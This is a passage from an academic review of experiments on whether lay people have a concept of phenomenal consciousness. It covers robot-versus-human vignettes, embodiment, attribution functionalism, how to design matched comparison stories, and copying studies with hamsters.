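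Another reading of the same data fits the original plan for matched pairs better. Lay participants rated pain 3.61 points higher for the student than for the robot, although both received a shock and then left the box alone. According to a note in the 2010 article, functional and behavioural properties could not plausibly explain this difference, which would have to come from attention to how the states feel. If that is right, the lay answers about pain are evidence that people do have a concept of felt pain. Chalmers replied similarly to a later study that used Jimmy, arguing that people might have narrower concepts of this kind even if they lack the general concept of phenomenal consciousness.

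Even for seeing red, lay participants' ratings were 0.83 points lower for the robot, Jimmy, than for Timmy. That difference is about 2.7 times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants were willing to say that Jimmy saw red, but they were less sure of it than they were about Timmy.

Anyone who rejects this reading has to say that the two agents were not matched. Sytsma and Machery had already conceded that the agents might not be, and hoped only that the mismatch would be smaller than with a company.

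It probably is smaller, but that does not make Jimmy functionally equivalent to Timmy. The story matches the two in only one task. It also describes Jimmy as a relatively simple robot, which implies that less is going on inside it than inside a student. If readers think of pain as a state that spoils moods, interrupts plans and stays in memory, the story gives them no reason to suppose that Jimmy has such a state. Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, also concluded from experiments on lay people that robots have limits as "artificial experiencers".

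### Philosophers as a calibration group

The philosophers addressed the other half of the dilemma by serving as a calibration group. They were presumed to have the phenomenal concept, so their answers would show whether a pair of entities could reveal it. Sytsma and Machery expected most philosophers, though not all, to use the concept when answering. If the stories were well made, philosophers would on average say that the student saw red and felt pain, and that the robot did neither. When early results fit this prediction, Sytsma and Machery took it as a sign that they had chosen the robot well. They also settled for the more modest question of whether lay people share philosophers' intuitions about these states.

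Philosophers' training may have shaped their answers, so Sytsma, in *Phenomenological Obviousness and the New Science of Consciousness*, prefers to ask people who have the experiences but lack the training. This is a good reason not to treat philosophers' answers as evidence of what everybody knows. It is a weaker objection to using philosophers for calibration, because a calibration group only needs to have the concept, even if its members acquired it through training.

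However, a seminar may teach more than the concept. Students of the philosophy of mind spend weeks on imaginary systems that behave intelligently and supposedly feel nothing. They may come away believing that machines feel nothing, and report that belief when asked about Jimmy. A lay person with the same concept of feeling who had never been taught this view might sincerely say that Jimmy sees red. Reuter notes that Sytsma and Machery themselves thought an education in philosophy might change people's intuitions about consciousness, but their comparison cannot show whether it gives people a new concept or a new opinion about robots.

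Careful thought alone does not seem to explain why philosophers answer differently from lay people. In later work that Sytsma describes, he and Machery gave lay people the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems with tempting wrong answers, and found no correlation between their scores and what they said about Jimmy. In a second study, participants took the test first, to put them in a reflective mood. In a third, they read about Jimmy on a very poor printout, because earlier research suggested that hard-to-read text makes people think more carefully. Each time, a majority still said that the robot saw the colour of the box (in the second study, a majority of those who had got at least one problem right).

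A bigger weakness is that the philosophers only mildly denied that Jimmy saw red. Their average of 3.48 for "Jimmy saw red" is about half a point below "not sure", with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 3.1 to 3.9. Their answers also varied widely. Given the average and standard deviation, at least a fifth of them must have chosen "not sure" or higher, whatever the distribution, and if it was roughly a bell curve, the share was closer to half. So if we take philosophers as the standard, people who have the concept can give many different answers about whether a robot sees red, and we learn very little about which concepts a lay person has from his or her saying yes.

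Nor did the philosophers treat the two states alike. Sytsma describes them as treating pain and seeing red analogously, and they did put both below the midpoint for the robot. But they rated Jimmy's seeing red 1.46 points above its feeling pain, a gap of almost six standard errors. It helps to compare the robot with the student in each case:

| Student's rating minus robot's rating | Lay participants | Philosophers |
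|---|---|---|
| Seeing red | 0.83 | 2.42 |
| Feeling pain | 3.61 | 4.42 |
| Extra gap for pain | 2.78 | 2.00 |

Both groups were far less willing to say that the robot felt pain than that it saw red. This gap was somewhat larger among lay participants (2.78) than among philosophers (2.00), but the difference is only about one and a half standard errors and could easily be chance. Philosophers were clearly less willing than lay participants to say that the robot saw red, but this doesn't show that only one of the groups treats seeing red and feeling pain as the same kind of state.

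There is also a risk of circularity. If the philosophers had said that Jimmy saw red, Sytsma and Machery would presumably have decided that the robot was a poor choice and looked for another, because they assumed that most philosophers have the concept. No result from the philosophers could then count against the assumption that they have the concept or that they used it in answering, only against the story. An experimenter who kept adjusting the robot until philosophers gave the expected answers would have a test of agreement with philosophers, which might not be a test of having the concept.

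Wyrwa raises a related problem with the questions. Philosophers often use "seeing red" as an example of a felt state, but this is a convention in their field, and everyday speakers may use the phrase without thinking about how red looks to anyone. Several critics have objected that it can mean just telling red things from others. Researchers who start by assuming that everyone uses the phrase to mean a felt state have assumed part of what they set out to discover.

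One solution is to ask the calibration group for reasons as well as ratings. Wyrwa suggests a pilot study in which scholars of consciousness read the candidate vignettes and say whether they ascribe a state because they take it to be felt. An experimenter could then keep only the vignettes that drew the expected ratings for the right reason. Sytsma and Machery collected explanations in their study. Sytsma reports that philosophers who denied that Jimmy saw red tended to cite the felt side of seeing, while lay people who denied it did not. These explanations support their conclusion better than the average ratings do, because they bear directly on what people had in mind. But they come only from people who denied that Jimmy saw red, who were a minority of the lay participants, judging by the average rating. People may also rely on a concept without putting it into words in a comment box.

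### Pleasure, displeasure and where pain is

Sytsma and Machery also asked why lay people would say that a simple robot sees red but deny that it feels pain. They proposed that lay people sort states by whether they have valence, that is, whether they are pleasant or disagreeable for whoever is in them. Pain is disagreeable, whereas seeing a red box is usually neither. On this account, lay people do have an idea of subjective experience, but they care about whether the subject likes or dislikes it, and they think a simple robot can't like or dislike anything.

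On this account, people should find it harder to ascribe a perception to a robot if the perception is pleasant or unpleasant, which the distinction between perceptions and bodily sensations does not predict. In Sytsma and Machery's second study, 106 lay participants rated whether Jimmy or Timmy smelled banana or felt anger. Timmy averaged 5.8 for both. Jimmy averaged 3.06 for anger, a clear denial, and 3.89 for the smell of banana, very close to "not sure". So people were more hesitant to say that the robot smelled a banana than an earlier group had been to say that it saw a red box, as the account predicts if the smell is pleasant.

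The third study varied the smell. It compared banana and vomit with isoamyl acetate, a compound that smells of bananas but whose name means nothing to most people. This is a neat idea, because readers who don't recognise the name have no reason to think of the smell as nice or nasty. The 177 lay participants gave these averages:

| Smell | Timmy | Jimmy |
|---|---|---|
| Isoamyl acetate | 5.68 | 5.31 |
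| Banana | 5.62 | 4.11 |
| Vomit | 5.48 | 4.15 |

Participants readily said that the robot smelled the unfamiliar chemical but were undecided about the two familiar smells. These differences were significant in direct comparisons (p = .02 for banana and .04 for vomit). However, the overall analysis showed no effect of the type of smell and no interaction between smell and agent, so the evidence that smell mattered more for the robot than for the student is weak. The unfamiliar smell also differs from the others in more than valence. "Isoamyl acetate" sounds like something a laboratory instrument would detect, and participants might have said that the robot smelled it for that reason alone.

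Sytsma gave up the account a few years later. *Revisiting the Valence Account* (2013) reports new evidence against it and offers another explanation. Other experimenters also found that people's ascriptions of smells and emotions to a simple robot did not depend on valence. According to the new explanation, which Sytsma calls the naive account, lay people tend to regard redness as a quality of the box and pain as a quality of the injured body part, rather than as qualities of mental states. They therefore think that Jimmy can see red, because the red is on the box, but cannot feel pain, because a metal arm is not the sort of thing that has pain in it.

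This fits the finding that most people think a wounded soldier can have a pain he doesn't feel, but it fits the results for smells less well. A smell seems to belong to the banana just as a colour belongs to the box, so people should have been as willing to say that Jimmy smelled the banana as that it saw red. They may have doubted that a robot has anything to smell with, but if so, they were again relying on an assumption about its function.

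If the naive account is right, participants might deny that Jimmy the robot felt pain because of what its arm is made of, without considering what it experiences. The robot would then differ from the student in a third respect, besides function and feeling, and the 3.61-point gap for pain would be weak evidence about whether people have a phenomenal concept. Questions about colour could instead miss a phenomenal concept that people do have. If people think of seeing red mainly as learning a fact about a box, they may have no reason to use their concept of how red looks.

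### Systems that can hold a conversation

Experimenters can learn something about how similar the second entity should be to a person by changing one of its features at a time. Sytsma and Machery later described Jimmy either as having a face, with changing expressions on a computer monitor, or as having none. Sytsma reports that, with or without the face, lay people tended to say that Jimmy saw blue (the colour used in that study) and to deny that it felt pain. Apparently, making a robot look a little more human does not make it similar enough to a person in the respect that matters here.

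When the first Jimmy studies appeared, an artificial system that could discuss its day, answer follow-up questions and apologise for a mistake existed only in fiction, so a vignette about one in effect described a character like Data from Star Trek. Many participants now use such systems every week. In a survey published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States about ChatGPT, and a majority thought there was at least some possibility that it had subjective experiences. People who used it more often tended to attribute more experience to it. Like other surveys about which entities have feelings, this one doesn't show whether people had in mind felt experience or something more like clever and sympathetic conversation.

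Conversational systems are unusual candidates for the second entity because they talk much like people but have hardly any physical resemblance to them. How good a comparison they make therefore depends on the state being tested. A chatbot can't pull back from a hot plate, limp or lose its appetite, so for pain it has the same defect as Acme, and participants who deny that it is in pain may just be noticing that it has no body to hurt. But people show regret and disappointment largely through what they say and decide. For these states, a system and a person could produce the same words in the same exchange, and the experimenter could show participants that exchange instead of asking them to trust a description.

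But the match in words has a weakness. People who know that such a system learned from human writing can explain why it would write "I'm so sorry to hear that" whether or not it was sorry. They may conclude that its words have different causes from a person's, which is a functional difference, and discount them. Participants who don't know this, or don't think of it, may take the same words at face value. The two groups could give opposite answers even if they have the same concept of feeling, so an experimenter would need to ask what participants believe about how the system works.

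Calibration is also harder with a system that converses fluently. Sytsma and Machery could expect most philosophers to deny that a box-moving robot feels anything, but more of them may hesitate to say the same of a fluent system. If the calibration group doesn't separate the system from a person, the experimenter has the same problem as with Data.

Jimmy may also need to be recalibrated. The averages of 5.15 and 2.54 come from readers whose idea of a robot was based more on factories and films than on daily use. A reader today may well picture "a relatively simple robot" that follows instructions as something that understands speech and could explain afterwards why it avoided the red box. The robot that participants imagine would then be much closer to Timmy than it was in 2010, even with the same vignette.

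## Same behaviour, different material: do people believe the match?

An experimenter can tell readers that a second entity behaves exactly as a person would and differs only in its material, instead of looking for a machine that resembles a person closely enough. For example, a story might describe two Davids, one of flesh and one of metal and silicon. Both pull back from the hot plate, complain about it at dinner and cook more carefully the next day. The comparison works only to the extent that readers believe the description.

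### Four versions of David

The philosopher Bryce Huebner published two experiments of this kind in 2010. He combined a human or robot body with a human brain or computer processor to make four entities, and each participant judged only one. According to Knobe's *Finding the Mind in the Body* (2011), the robot in these stories behaves exactly like a human on all possible psychological tests.

In the first experiment, 95 people rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, with one sentence that ascribed a belief (such as "David believes that 2+2=4") and another that ascribed pain. In the second, 109 people rated sentences that ascribed a belief and a feeling of happiness. Huebner then sorted the answers into agreement, disagreement and neither. Each cell of the table gives the sizes of those three groups, from largest to smallest.

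| Entity | Belief (first experiment) | Pain | Belief (second experiment) | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human body, brain | 16, 6, 0 | 18, 4, 0 | 22, 3, 2 | 22, 7, 0 |
| Human body, processor | 16, 5, 4 or 14, 10, 1 | 11, 8, 6 | 20, 4, 4 | 12, 9, 7 |
| Robot body, brain | 15, 5, 3 | 9, 7, 7 | 19, 5, 2 | 15, 7, 4 |
| Robot body, processor | 16, 9, 0 | 14, 6, 5 | 21, 5, 2 | 11, 11, 6 |

(Huebner's notes state the counts for two of the pain cells. The rest follow from his chi-square values, which measure how far the answers depart from an even three-way split. For a group of known size, each value fits only one set of whole numbers, or two sets in one case. The notes give 27 people for belief and 29 for happiness in the last human-with-a-brain group, without explanation.)

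For pain in a human with a processor, 11 people agreed, 6 were neutral and 8 disagreed. For pain in a robot with a brain, 9 agreed, 7 were neutral and 7 disagreed. In the other cells, the chi-square values aren't enough to determine which group gave which answer, but the largest group presumably agreed wherever the question was about belief or about an ordinary human. The group of 14 for pain in a robot with a processor almost certainly disagreed, because that entity differed most from the ordinary human in the statistical comparisons.

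About four in five people said that the ordinary human felt pain, but replacing either the body or the brain brought agreement below half. Responses to each of the three altered versions differed reliably from responses to the ordinary human (p = .014 for the human with a processor, .027 for the robot with a brain, and below .001 for the robot with a processor), but the three did not differ reliably from one another. Looking human was evidently not enough to convince most people that David felt pain if he had a processor in his head.

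The brain may matter more for happiness than the body does. Happiness ratings for the ordinary human differed reliably from those for both versions with a processor (p = .041 and .004), but not from those for the robot with a human brain. Ratings of belief did not differ significantly between the four entities in either experiment. Oddly, only 16 of 22 people agreed that the ordinary human believed that 2+2=4. Perhaps some thought "believes" was too weak a word for something people know.

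Knobe overstates the happiness result when he retells it. He says that people are willing to say that the robot believes that triangles have three sides but unwilling to say that it feels happy when it gets what it wants. But people were divided about whether the robot with a processor felt happy. Whichever group is which, at most 11 of the 28 people who judged that robot disagreed that it felt happy, and their answers did not differ significantly from an even split (p = .41).

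### The interaction that did not appear

Huebner tested whether the gap between the four entities was larger for feelings than for beliefs, and found no significant interaction in either experiment (p = .130 with pain and .159 with happiness). The results are usually taken to mean that material matters for feelings and not for beliefs, but that conclusion requires such an interaction.

The entities differed significantly for pain but not for belief, which does not establish that people treat the two states differently. The belief result means only that the experiment failed to detect a difference. In the first experiment it came fairly close to detecting one (p = .083), and the largest gap in belief was between the same two entities, the ordinary human and the robot with a processor. Readers may therefore simply have thought that the altered Davids had a bit less of a mind overall.

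Overall, people accepted sentences about belief more readily than those about pain or happiness. This doesn't show that having a processor matters less for belief, because the same difference could appear even if a processor lowered every rating by the same amount. Huebner concluded that people put no biological conditions on belief. When a referee objected that this went beyond the data, he pointed to other studies in which people ascribe beliefs to robots, animals, groups and supernatural beings.

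People may still treat pain and belief differently, despite the missing interaction. The first experiment had only 22 to 25 people per entity, so it could easily have missed a sizeable interaction. The test also covered all four entities, while the most important comparison is between the ordinary human and the ordinary robot. If the 14 people in the robot's pain cell were disagreeing, agreement about pain fell from 82 per cent for the human to between 20 and 24 per cent for the robot, while agreement about belief fell only from 73 to 64 per cent. That looks like a large difference between the states. But striking contrasts are easy to find once the results are in, so a new experiment would have to specify this comparison in advance and recruit enough people to test it.

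### A chair, some aliens and the right kind of body

Knobe draws a stronger conclusion from Huebner's robot. He argues that because the robot behaves just as a person does, the difference in what people ascribe to it must come from the body, from "our faces, our flesh, our biological nature". This applies the embodiment hypothesis to robots. Reuter finds some consensus in the literature that physical constitution is central to how people ascribe conscious states, and names Phelan and Wesley Buckwalter as dissenters.

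Researchers have meant two different things by the hypothesis. The strong form, which *The Analytic Functionalists Were (Probably) Right!* argues against, is that people think only something with the right kind of biological body can have feelings. The weaker form is that the body makes some difference to people's answers even when they take function to be the same. An experimenter building a matched pair only needs to worry about the weaker form.

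Knobe and Prinz's enchanted chair counts against the strong form. Participants were willing to say that the chair could feel happy or sad, although it has no flesh. Knobe and Prinz had included it to find out why people are reluctant to attribute feelings to companies. One possibility was that companies are physically too unlike human beings. The other was that people follow a narrower rule, for example one against attributing feelings to agents that consist of other agents. The chair's high score led them to favour the narrower rule. That rule would explain the answers about Acme, but it gives no reason to deny that a robot can feel happy, since a robot doesn't consist of other agents.

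The chair is a poor match for the company, because a sorceress had given the chair a mind and no one had enchanted Acme. Knobe and Prinz acknowledged that they had no data on an enchanted corporation. That would have been a better comparison, because only the agent's make-up would have differed.

Fiala, Arico and Nichols, in a discussion with Sytsma, call it practically a platitude of our culture that robots can't feel pain or emotion. A participant who repeats it may not have thought about the particular robot in the story. Aliens are a useful alternative because few people have a settled opinion about a species that an experimenter has just invented.

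Johnson and Knowles, in *Do you believe that aliens feel pain?* (2023), gave four groups of participants a story about a meeting between an alien and a human. A fifth group, the control, read about a similar meeting between two humans. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how likely the alien was to have a certain belief and how likely it was to be able to have pain. The stories differed in whether the alien showed appropriate behaviour and functional signs, and in whether it had humanoid features. People were more willing to ascribe pain when the alien showed the behaviour, and more willing still when it also had a humanoid body. Their ascriptions of belief depended mostly on the behaviour and little on the body.

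Johnson and Knowles take this to support John Stuart Mill's account that we know other minds by analogy, from bodies and actions like our own. The finding fits the weaker form of the embodiment hypothesis, and fits it better than the chair does. But readers will presumably suppose that an alien with a humanoid body also has skin that can burn, a face that can show distress and something like nerves connecting them, so they may be responding to what they think the body does rather than to its anatomy.

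### What readers infer from metal

Phelan has turned this suspicion into a general theory. In *Attribution Functionalism* (2026), Phelan defends the view that functional information alone directly guides people when they ascribe mental states, felt ones included. Let F be what a reader believes about an entity's abilities and the workings of its inner states, and let B be the make-up of its body. The view then amounts to

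P(reader ascribes the state | F, B) = P(reader ascribes the state | F)

for pain just as much as for belief. The embodiment hypothesis denies that the two sides are equal for felt states.

Bodies can still matter. Someone who learns that David is made of metal may conclude that a burn won't keep him awake at night, and deny that he feels pain for that reason. On Phelan's view, that is the only way in which metal can matter. The argument therefore depends on F being the reader's own belief, which can differ from what the experimenter intended. Huebner may have described his four Davids as perfectly matched and still have had participants who thought that the one with the processor matched the others only in outward behaviour.

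Buckwalter and Phelan have some direct evidence that such assumptions change people's answers. In their two experiments on smells and felt emotions in a simple robot, which counted against the valence account, people's answers varied instead with functional assumptions about the robot. The robot was always a machine, so a rule that machines can't feel would not predict this variation. A defender of embodiment can still accept the finding, because the weaker form of the hypothesis allows function to matter too.

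*The Analytic Functionalists Were (Probably) Right!* summarises Phelan and Buckwalter's 2012 article as finding that participants were no less willing to ascribe happiness and anger to a disembodied ghost than to his human counterpart, provided that the ghost's states had the appropriate causes and effects. Phelan and Buckwalter also reviewed earlier studies of robots, cyborgs, corporations and God, and found that several important ones had not controlled for function.

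Like the chair, the ghost suggests that people don't think feelings require flesh. It is less useful for deciding whether people are reluctant to attribute feelings to silicon. Ghosts in familiar stories resent wrongs and miss the living, so readers may have assumed that this one had feelings because of those stories. A ghost was also once a person. People could believe that he kept his feelings when he lost his body and still doubt that anyone could create feelings using a processor.

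Phelan (2026) challenges the evidence for embodiment. Two studies show that the "embodied" entities in the key experiments seemed to have a richer set of abilities than the entities they were compared with. The experimenters meant to vary the body, but their stories also varied the functions people inferred. Phelan concludes that little compelling evidence remains against even the extreme form of attribution functionalism.

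This is a strong criticism of the old experiments, and it shifts the burden of proof. It is weaker as an argument that the body has no effect of its own, because the body and the functions readers inferred varied together, so either or both may be responsible. To show that function explains the whole difference, an experiment would have to get readers to infer the same functions for both entities and find that they no longer attribute more pain or happiness to one than the other.

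### What defenders of embodiment can reply

Defenders can ask what would count against attribution functionalism. Almost any change of material will lead some reader to infer something about function. If functionalists can appeal to such an inference whenever the body seems to matter, without specifying it beforehand, no experiment could count against their view. In Huebner's case, functionalists would have to name an ability and show that readers denied it to the David with a processor, even though he passed every test that a human passes.

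Defenders can also argue that if a more human body simply suggested a more capable being, it should raise ascriptions of belief as well as pain. In the alien study, it had little effect on belief. The contrast is even sharper in an experiment that Knobe ran with the psychologist Kurt Gray and others. They used photographs from a book in which each model appears twice, in the same position and with the same expression, once clothed and once naked. Each participant saw one photograph and judged how capable the model was of various things compared with the average person. Participants rated the naked models lower on planning and self-control but higher on feeling fear and pleasure. Gray found the same tendency when he gave people information about someone's blood type or asked them to judge someone's attractiveness.

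This is probably the best evidence for embodiment. Both photographs show the same person, whose nerves and brain are the same with or without clothes, and nobody would say that nakedness makes a person more capable in general. A functionalist can answer that fear and pleasure have bodily causes and effects, such as shivering and blushing, and that a naked body brings these to mind. This is reasonable, but it is also an example of the after-the-fact inference that defenders complain about. The photographs don't test whether people would deny that a robot has feelings, since the models were all human and participants presumably all thought the models could feel.

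People's own explanations suggest the same. Sytsma told Huebner that participants who denied pain to a simple robot tended to say that it was metal, mechanical or non-biological. "Mechanical" is ambiguous, because it can describe what something is made of or how it works.

Even if defenders of embodiment are right, and people deny that a metal David is in pain while believing he is functionally just like the other David, this would not show that people have a phenomenal concept, since by "pain" they might mean damaged tissue. Phelan, replying to comments on *The Analytic Functionalists Were (Probably) Right!*, says that ordinary people hold roughly this view, on which pain is physical damage and the experience of pain represents it. Happiness is a safer state to ask about because there is no obvious injured body part for it to be in.

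Eric Thomson, the commenter who doubted that people use mental words to mean causal roles, proposed a test that keeps the material the same. In his example, the experience of a red sunset makes someone hop about clutching a toe. Thomson expects people to say that it is still the experience of a sunset because of how it feels. Phelan would expect the same answer, but because the experience still represents a sunset. To separate these explanations, the test would need two states that represent the same thing and differ only in feel, and such states are hard to describe.

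### Writing a pair that readers accept as matched

An experimenter who wants to vary only the material must first decide what to hold constant. A story that says only that David acts like a person doesn't specify how his inner states relate to one another. His processor could produce human behaviour through steps quite unlike those in a human brain, and many functionalists would then doubt that he had the same mental states as a person, or any at all. A reader with a functional concept of pain could share that doubt.

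It helps to write the role down before writing the story. In the notation used earlier for Lewis's method, a modest role for the pain of a burn might be

C(burn, x) ∧ C(x, pulling back) ∧ C(x, loss of concentration) ∧ C(x, wish for x to stop) ∧ C(x, later wariness of stoves)

The experimenter can then state that the two Davids match in everything on this list, and that this claim doesn't cover lower-level details such as blood pressure or the speed of individual signals. The dispute over whether depression needs headaches showed that what belongs on the list is an empirical question. One way to settle it is to ask a separate group of lay people what pain usually does to someone and include whatever most of them mention.

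The story should then describe these inner causes as well as the behaviour. If it contains only an "ouch" and a withdrawn hand, readers will invent the causes, and for a robot they may well imagine a programmer who typed in "ouch". A better version might read: "When David burns his hand, it puts him in a state that makes him pull back. For the next hour he keeps losing track of what he is doing, and he would give up his lunch to make the state stop." These sentences can be used for both entities, and only one further sentence has to differ, to place the state in David's brain or in his processor.

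Adleberg (2013) argues in *The Thought Experiments are Rigged* that people who understand a system as a mechanism are less likely to see it as an agent, and so less likely to think it conscious. Saying too much about the machinery could therefore skew their judgement. Adleberg calls an explanation mechanistic if it explains the system's behaviour by the causal roles of its physical parts. Block's nation of China is an obvious example, since the reader learns how the citizens run the body before having any chance to see it as an agent. Adleberg thinks this first impression tends to stick.

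If Adleberg is right, a paragraph about registers and voltages could by itself lower ratings of the robot's pain, and an experimenter could mistake this for an effect of silicon. The sample sentences above partly avoid the problem because they describe what David's state does, not how his parts act on one another. It also makes sense to introduce David as an individual before mentioning the processor. If an experimenter has to describe the robot's circuits, they should describe the person's neurons in the same way. One reader of *The Analytic Functionalists Were (Probably) Right!* wondered whether people who heard a detailed description of neurons and synapses might start to doubt that even a brain could be conscious. An experimenter can test this by running the pair both with and without the mechanical detail.

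### Asking what each entity can do

Participants may not believe the match even if the story is carefully written, so experimenters should ask them what each David can do. For example, they could ask whether he would work more slowly while the burn lasted, sleep badly that night, or remember the burn a month later. The questions should avoid words like "hurt" and "suffer", or they will again measure whether participants ascribe pain to him.

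It is hard to word these questions neutrally. Fiala, Arico and Nichols thought that participants in the Jimmy experiment had said the robot saw red only because they had no other way to say that it processed information about colour. They repeated the story with a green box and let people tick every statement that seemed right, including that Jimmy detected green, saw green, located the green box or identified it. Only 28 per cent of 25 participants ticked "saw" for Jimmy, compared with 57 per cent of 28 for Timmy, the ordinary student. The researchers concluded that the original question had inflated the robot's score.

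Sytsma thought the figures for the student, Timmy, looked wrong, because only half of the participants ticked that he detected green when he had just picked out a box by its colour. People cannot seriously have doubted that a normal undergraduate can do this. Sytsma suspected that the format had affected the answers. Two of the statements were about "green" and the others about "the green box", the order never changed, and people who took "detected" and "saw" to mean the same thing may have ticked only one of them.

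A repeat with 90 participants and a blue box had the same flaws, and the share ticking "saw" rose to 67.5 per cent for the student and 42 per cent for the robot. In a further study with 100 people, Sytsma mentioned the box in every statement, and slightly more than half ticked that the robot saw it. So the share of people who said the same robot saw the box varied a good deal with the sample and small changes of wording.

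The student's score is a useful check on the questions. If many people deny that an ordinary human can do something humans plainly do, the question is faulty, and equal answers for the robot would mean little. Instead of using a tick-list, experimenters would do better to have people rate each ability separately, in random order and in sentences of the same form. Sytsma also suggests that people take "detect" to mean "see". Asking what happens next, such as whether Jimmy would pick the blue box again tomorrow, leaves less room for this confusion.

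A pilot study can then compare the ratings for the two entities, and the experimenter can revise the story wherever the ratings differ. If readers think the robot would forget the burn, a sentence saying that it remembers may help. If they still think so after reading that sentence, they don't believe the stipulation, and the experimenter may need to use a less familiar kind of machine or an alien instead. A statistically nonsignificant difference is not enough reason to stop revising, because a small pilot can miss large differences. The experimenter should decide beforehand how big a gap in the ratings would be harmless, then use an equivalence test to show that the actual gap is smaller.

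An experimenter who pilots ten versions will also find one that looks balanced by luck, so the final version needs to be tested on new participants. Equal averages can mislead too. Half of the readers might think that a robot forgets its injuries at once and the other half that it never forgets anything, yet their average rating could match the average for a person. The experimenter therefore has to look at the spread of the ratings for each ability.

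Ideally, the people who rate abilities in the pilot are not the ones who later judge pain. A participant who has just answered twelve questions about what David does may treat the pain question as one more of the same kind. In the main experiment, the ability questions can come after the pain question, although the participant's judgement about David's feelings may then influence the answers.

### Why adjusting the results afterwards is a poor substitute

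Some experimenters will want to skip the piloting, measure inferred function along with pain, and control for it statistically. A regression can estimate how much pain ratings would differ between two entities that participants had rated as equally capable. If a difference remains, the material seems to cause it, and if none remains, function seems to explain the whole of the original difference.

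Adjusting for ratings of function works only if beliefs about function influence judgements about feeling and not the other way round. But a reader may decide straight away that metal can't feel, and then reason that a David who feels nothing would have no cause to lose sleep over a burn. The low rating for function then results from the judgement about feeling, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect the experiment was designed to detect.

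An invented example shows how bad this can get. Suppose that changing David's brain for a processor lowers the average rating of his pain by 2 points, purely because of the material. Participants infer his abilities from how much they think he feels, so the average rating of his abilities falls by 2 points as well. Within each group, people's views about his pain vary with a variance of 1, and the ability ratings contain that same variation plus random error, also with a variance of 1. Among people who read the same story, a one-point difference in ability rating then goes with a difference of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 points in pain rating. The regression yields

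adjusted gap = 2 − (0.5 × 2) = 1

The adjustment has removed half of the effect, even though beliefs about function did not produce it. A questionnaire with less random error would lead the adjustment to remove even more. If the error variance were only 0.25, the slope would be 0.8 and the adjusted gap would shrink to 0.4.

Now suppose that attribution functionalism is true. The processor lowers what people believe about David's abilities by 2 points, and this belief alone determines how much pain they ascribe to him. The questionnaire measures the belief with the same random error of variance 1. The slope is again 0.5 and the adjusted gap 1, but this time the gap remains only because an imperfect questionnaire removes just part of the influence of function. The data would be exactly the same under these two opposite explanations, so researchers could not distinguish them by adjusting further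 or recruiting more participants.

Balancing the entities in advance avoids most of this. If participants give both Davids the same abilities, there is nothing to adjust, and the abilities they were asked about can't explain a difference in pain or happiness. The check can still fail in one direction, because readers who think the metal David feels nothing may keep rating his abilities lower for that reason. An experimenter who insists on equal ratings will then end up with a metal David so human that everyone thinks he has feelings.

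Experimenters can find out how serious this problem is by changing people's views about feeling and checking whether their ratings of function change too. The fourth study in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), which concerns perfectly humanlike robots, offers a way to do this. Participants read a message in which an expert argues either that a robot could have a conscious mind or that it could not. The first argument is that the mind is a set of physical processes that a machine could replicate, and the second is that it is partly non-material. Participants then rate from 0 to 10 whether robots could eventually have conscious minds. An experimenter could add questions about what such a robot would do after a burn. The robot would be the same in both conditions, so if people who had read the argument for conscious robots predicted more sleepless nights for it, their ratings of function would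 depend partly on their views about feeling.

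## Describing exact duplicates and zombies

Experimenters need a long story and several pilot studies to persuade readers that a metal David can do everything a flesh David can. They can skip this work by describing a copy that matches a person molecule for molecule. The copy has an identical brain, so it has the same functional organisation as the original at every level of detail, down to headaches and blood pressure. It is also made of the same flesh, so readers can't cite the wrong material as a reason to deny that it feels pain. If readers accept the description, neither function nor material can explain a difference between their answers about the copy and the original.

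But readers then have little reason to give different answers. Someone with a concept of feeling would normally expect an exact copy of a person to feel what the person feels. Even Chalmers (2022), in *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, answers "Yes, of course!" to the question of whether a duplicate would be conscious. A copy can therefore be too similar to the original, as Data was to a human being.

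Experimenters can use a copy in two ways. They can say only that the copy is exact and ask whether it feels, which shows whether people think having such a body is enough for feeling. Or they can say that the copy feels nothing, which makes it a zombie in the philosophers' sense, and ask whether people can conceive of such a being or whether a word like "pain" still applies to it. The second method bears more directly on whether people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness, because it asks them to separate feeling from everything physical in thought, whatever they believe about real bodies.

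### Copying a hamster

The psychologist Bruce Hood took the idea for a copying experiment from *The Prestige*, a story about a stage magician with a machine that duplicates him. Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom (2012), in *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, showed 5- and 6-year-olds a scientific-looking machine with two metal boxes. The experimenter put a toy in one box, and after the machine buzzed, an identical toy was in the other. The experimenter then used a live hamster, with a sibling from the same litter as its "copy". Hood writes in HuffPost that the children learned that the hamster had a marble in its stomach, a blue heart and a broken back tooth. The experimenters also whispered the child's name to the hamster and showed it the child's drawing, and the child tickled it.

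A third of the children said the machine had failed and that the new hamster had none of these properties. The others were more likely to say that it had the marble, heart and tooth than that it remembered the name, drawing and tickling. According to Scientific American, about half of the children thought the hamsters would not share memories, and about 70 per cent thought so when the first hamster had a name, Dax.

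The physical properties provide a useful baseline, and so does another of the studies, in which children were more willing to believe that a copied digital camera held the original's recordings than that a copied hamster had the original's memories. But the only mental states tested were memories. The children were not asked whether the new hamster could feel pain or hunger, so the results provide little evidence about how they think about feeling. The word "remember" also makes the answers hard to interpret. Nobody had tickled the second hamster, so strictly speaking it could only seem to remember being tickled, however good the machine was. A philosopher of any school could therefore give the same answer as the children.

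*Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists* (Forstmann and Burgmer, 2015) turned the demonstration into a written story for adults. Scientists copy a laboratory hamster named Jimmy, and the story stresses that the copy, Bert, is 100 per cent identical. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether six physical and six mental attributes applied to each hamster. Jimmy's physical attributes included a scar and a limp, and his mental ones included a fear of a cruel intern and a vivid memory of his sister. Other groups read about hamsters without names, a human scientist or a robot. For the robot, computational attributes replaced the mental ones.

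| What the machine copied | Copy's mental rating | Drop from original, mental | Drop from original, physical | Extra mental drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamster with a name (98 people) | 3.91 | 2.85 | 0.93 | 1.92 |
| Hamster without a name (58) | 4.45 | 2.09 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| Human scientist (67) | 4.92 | 1.05 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Robot (55) | 5.94 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.01 |

Participants thought the copied hamster lost far more of its mental attributes than its physical ones, while the robot lost equally few of both. Forstmann and Burgmer conclude that adults intuitively think of mind and body as separate. But the effect was much smaller for the human scientist, and leaving out the hamsters' names almost halved the effect for hamsters.

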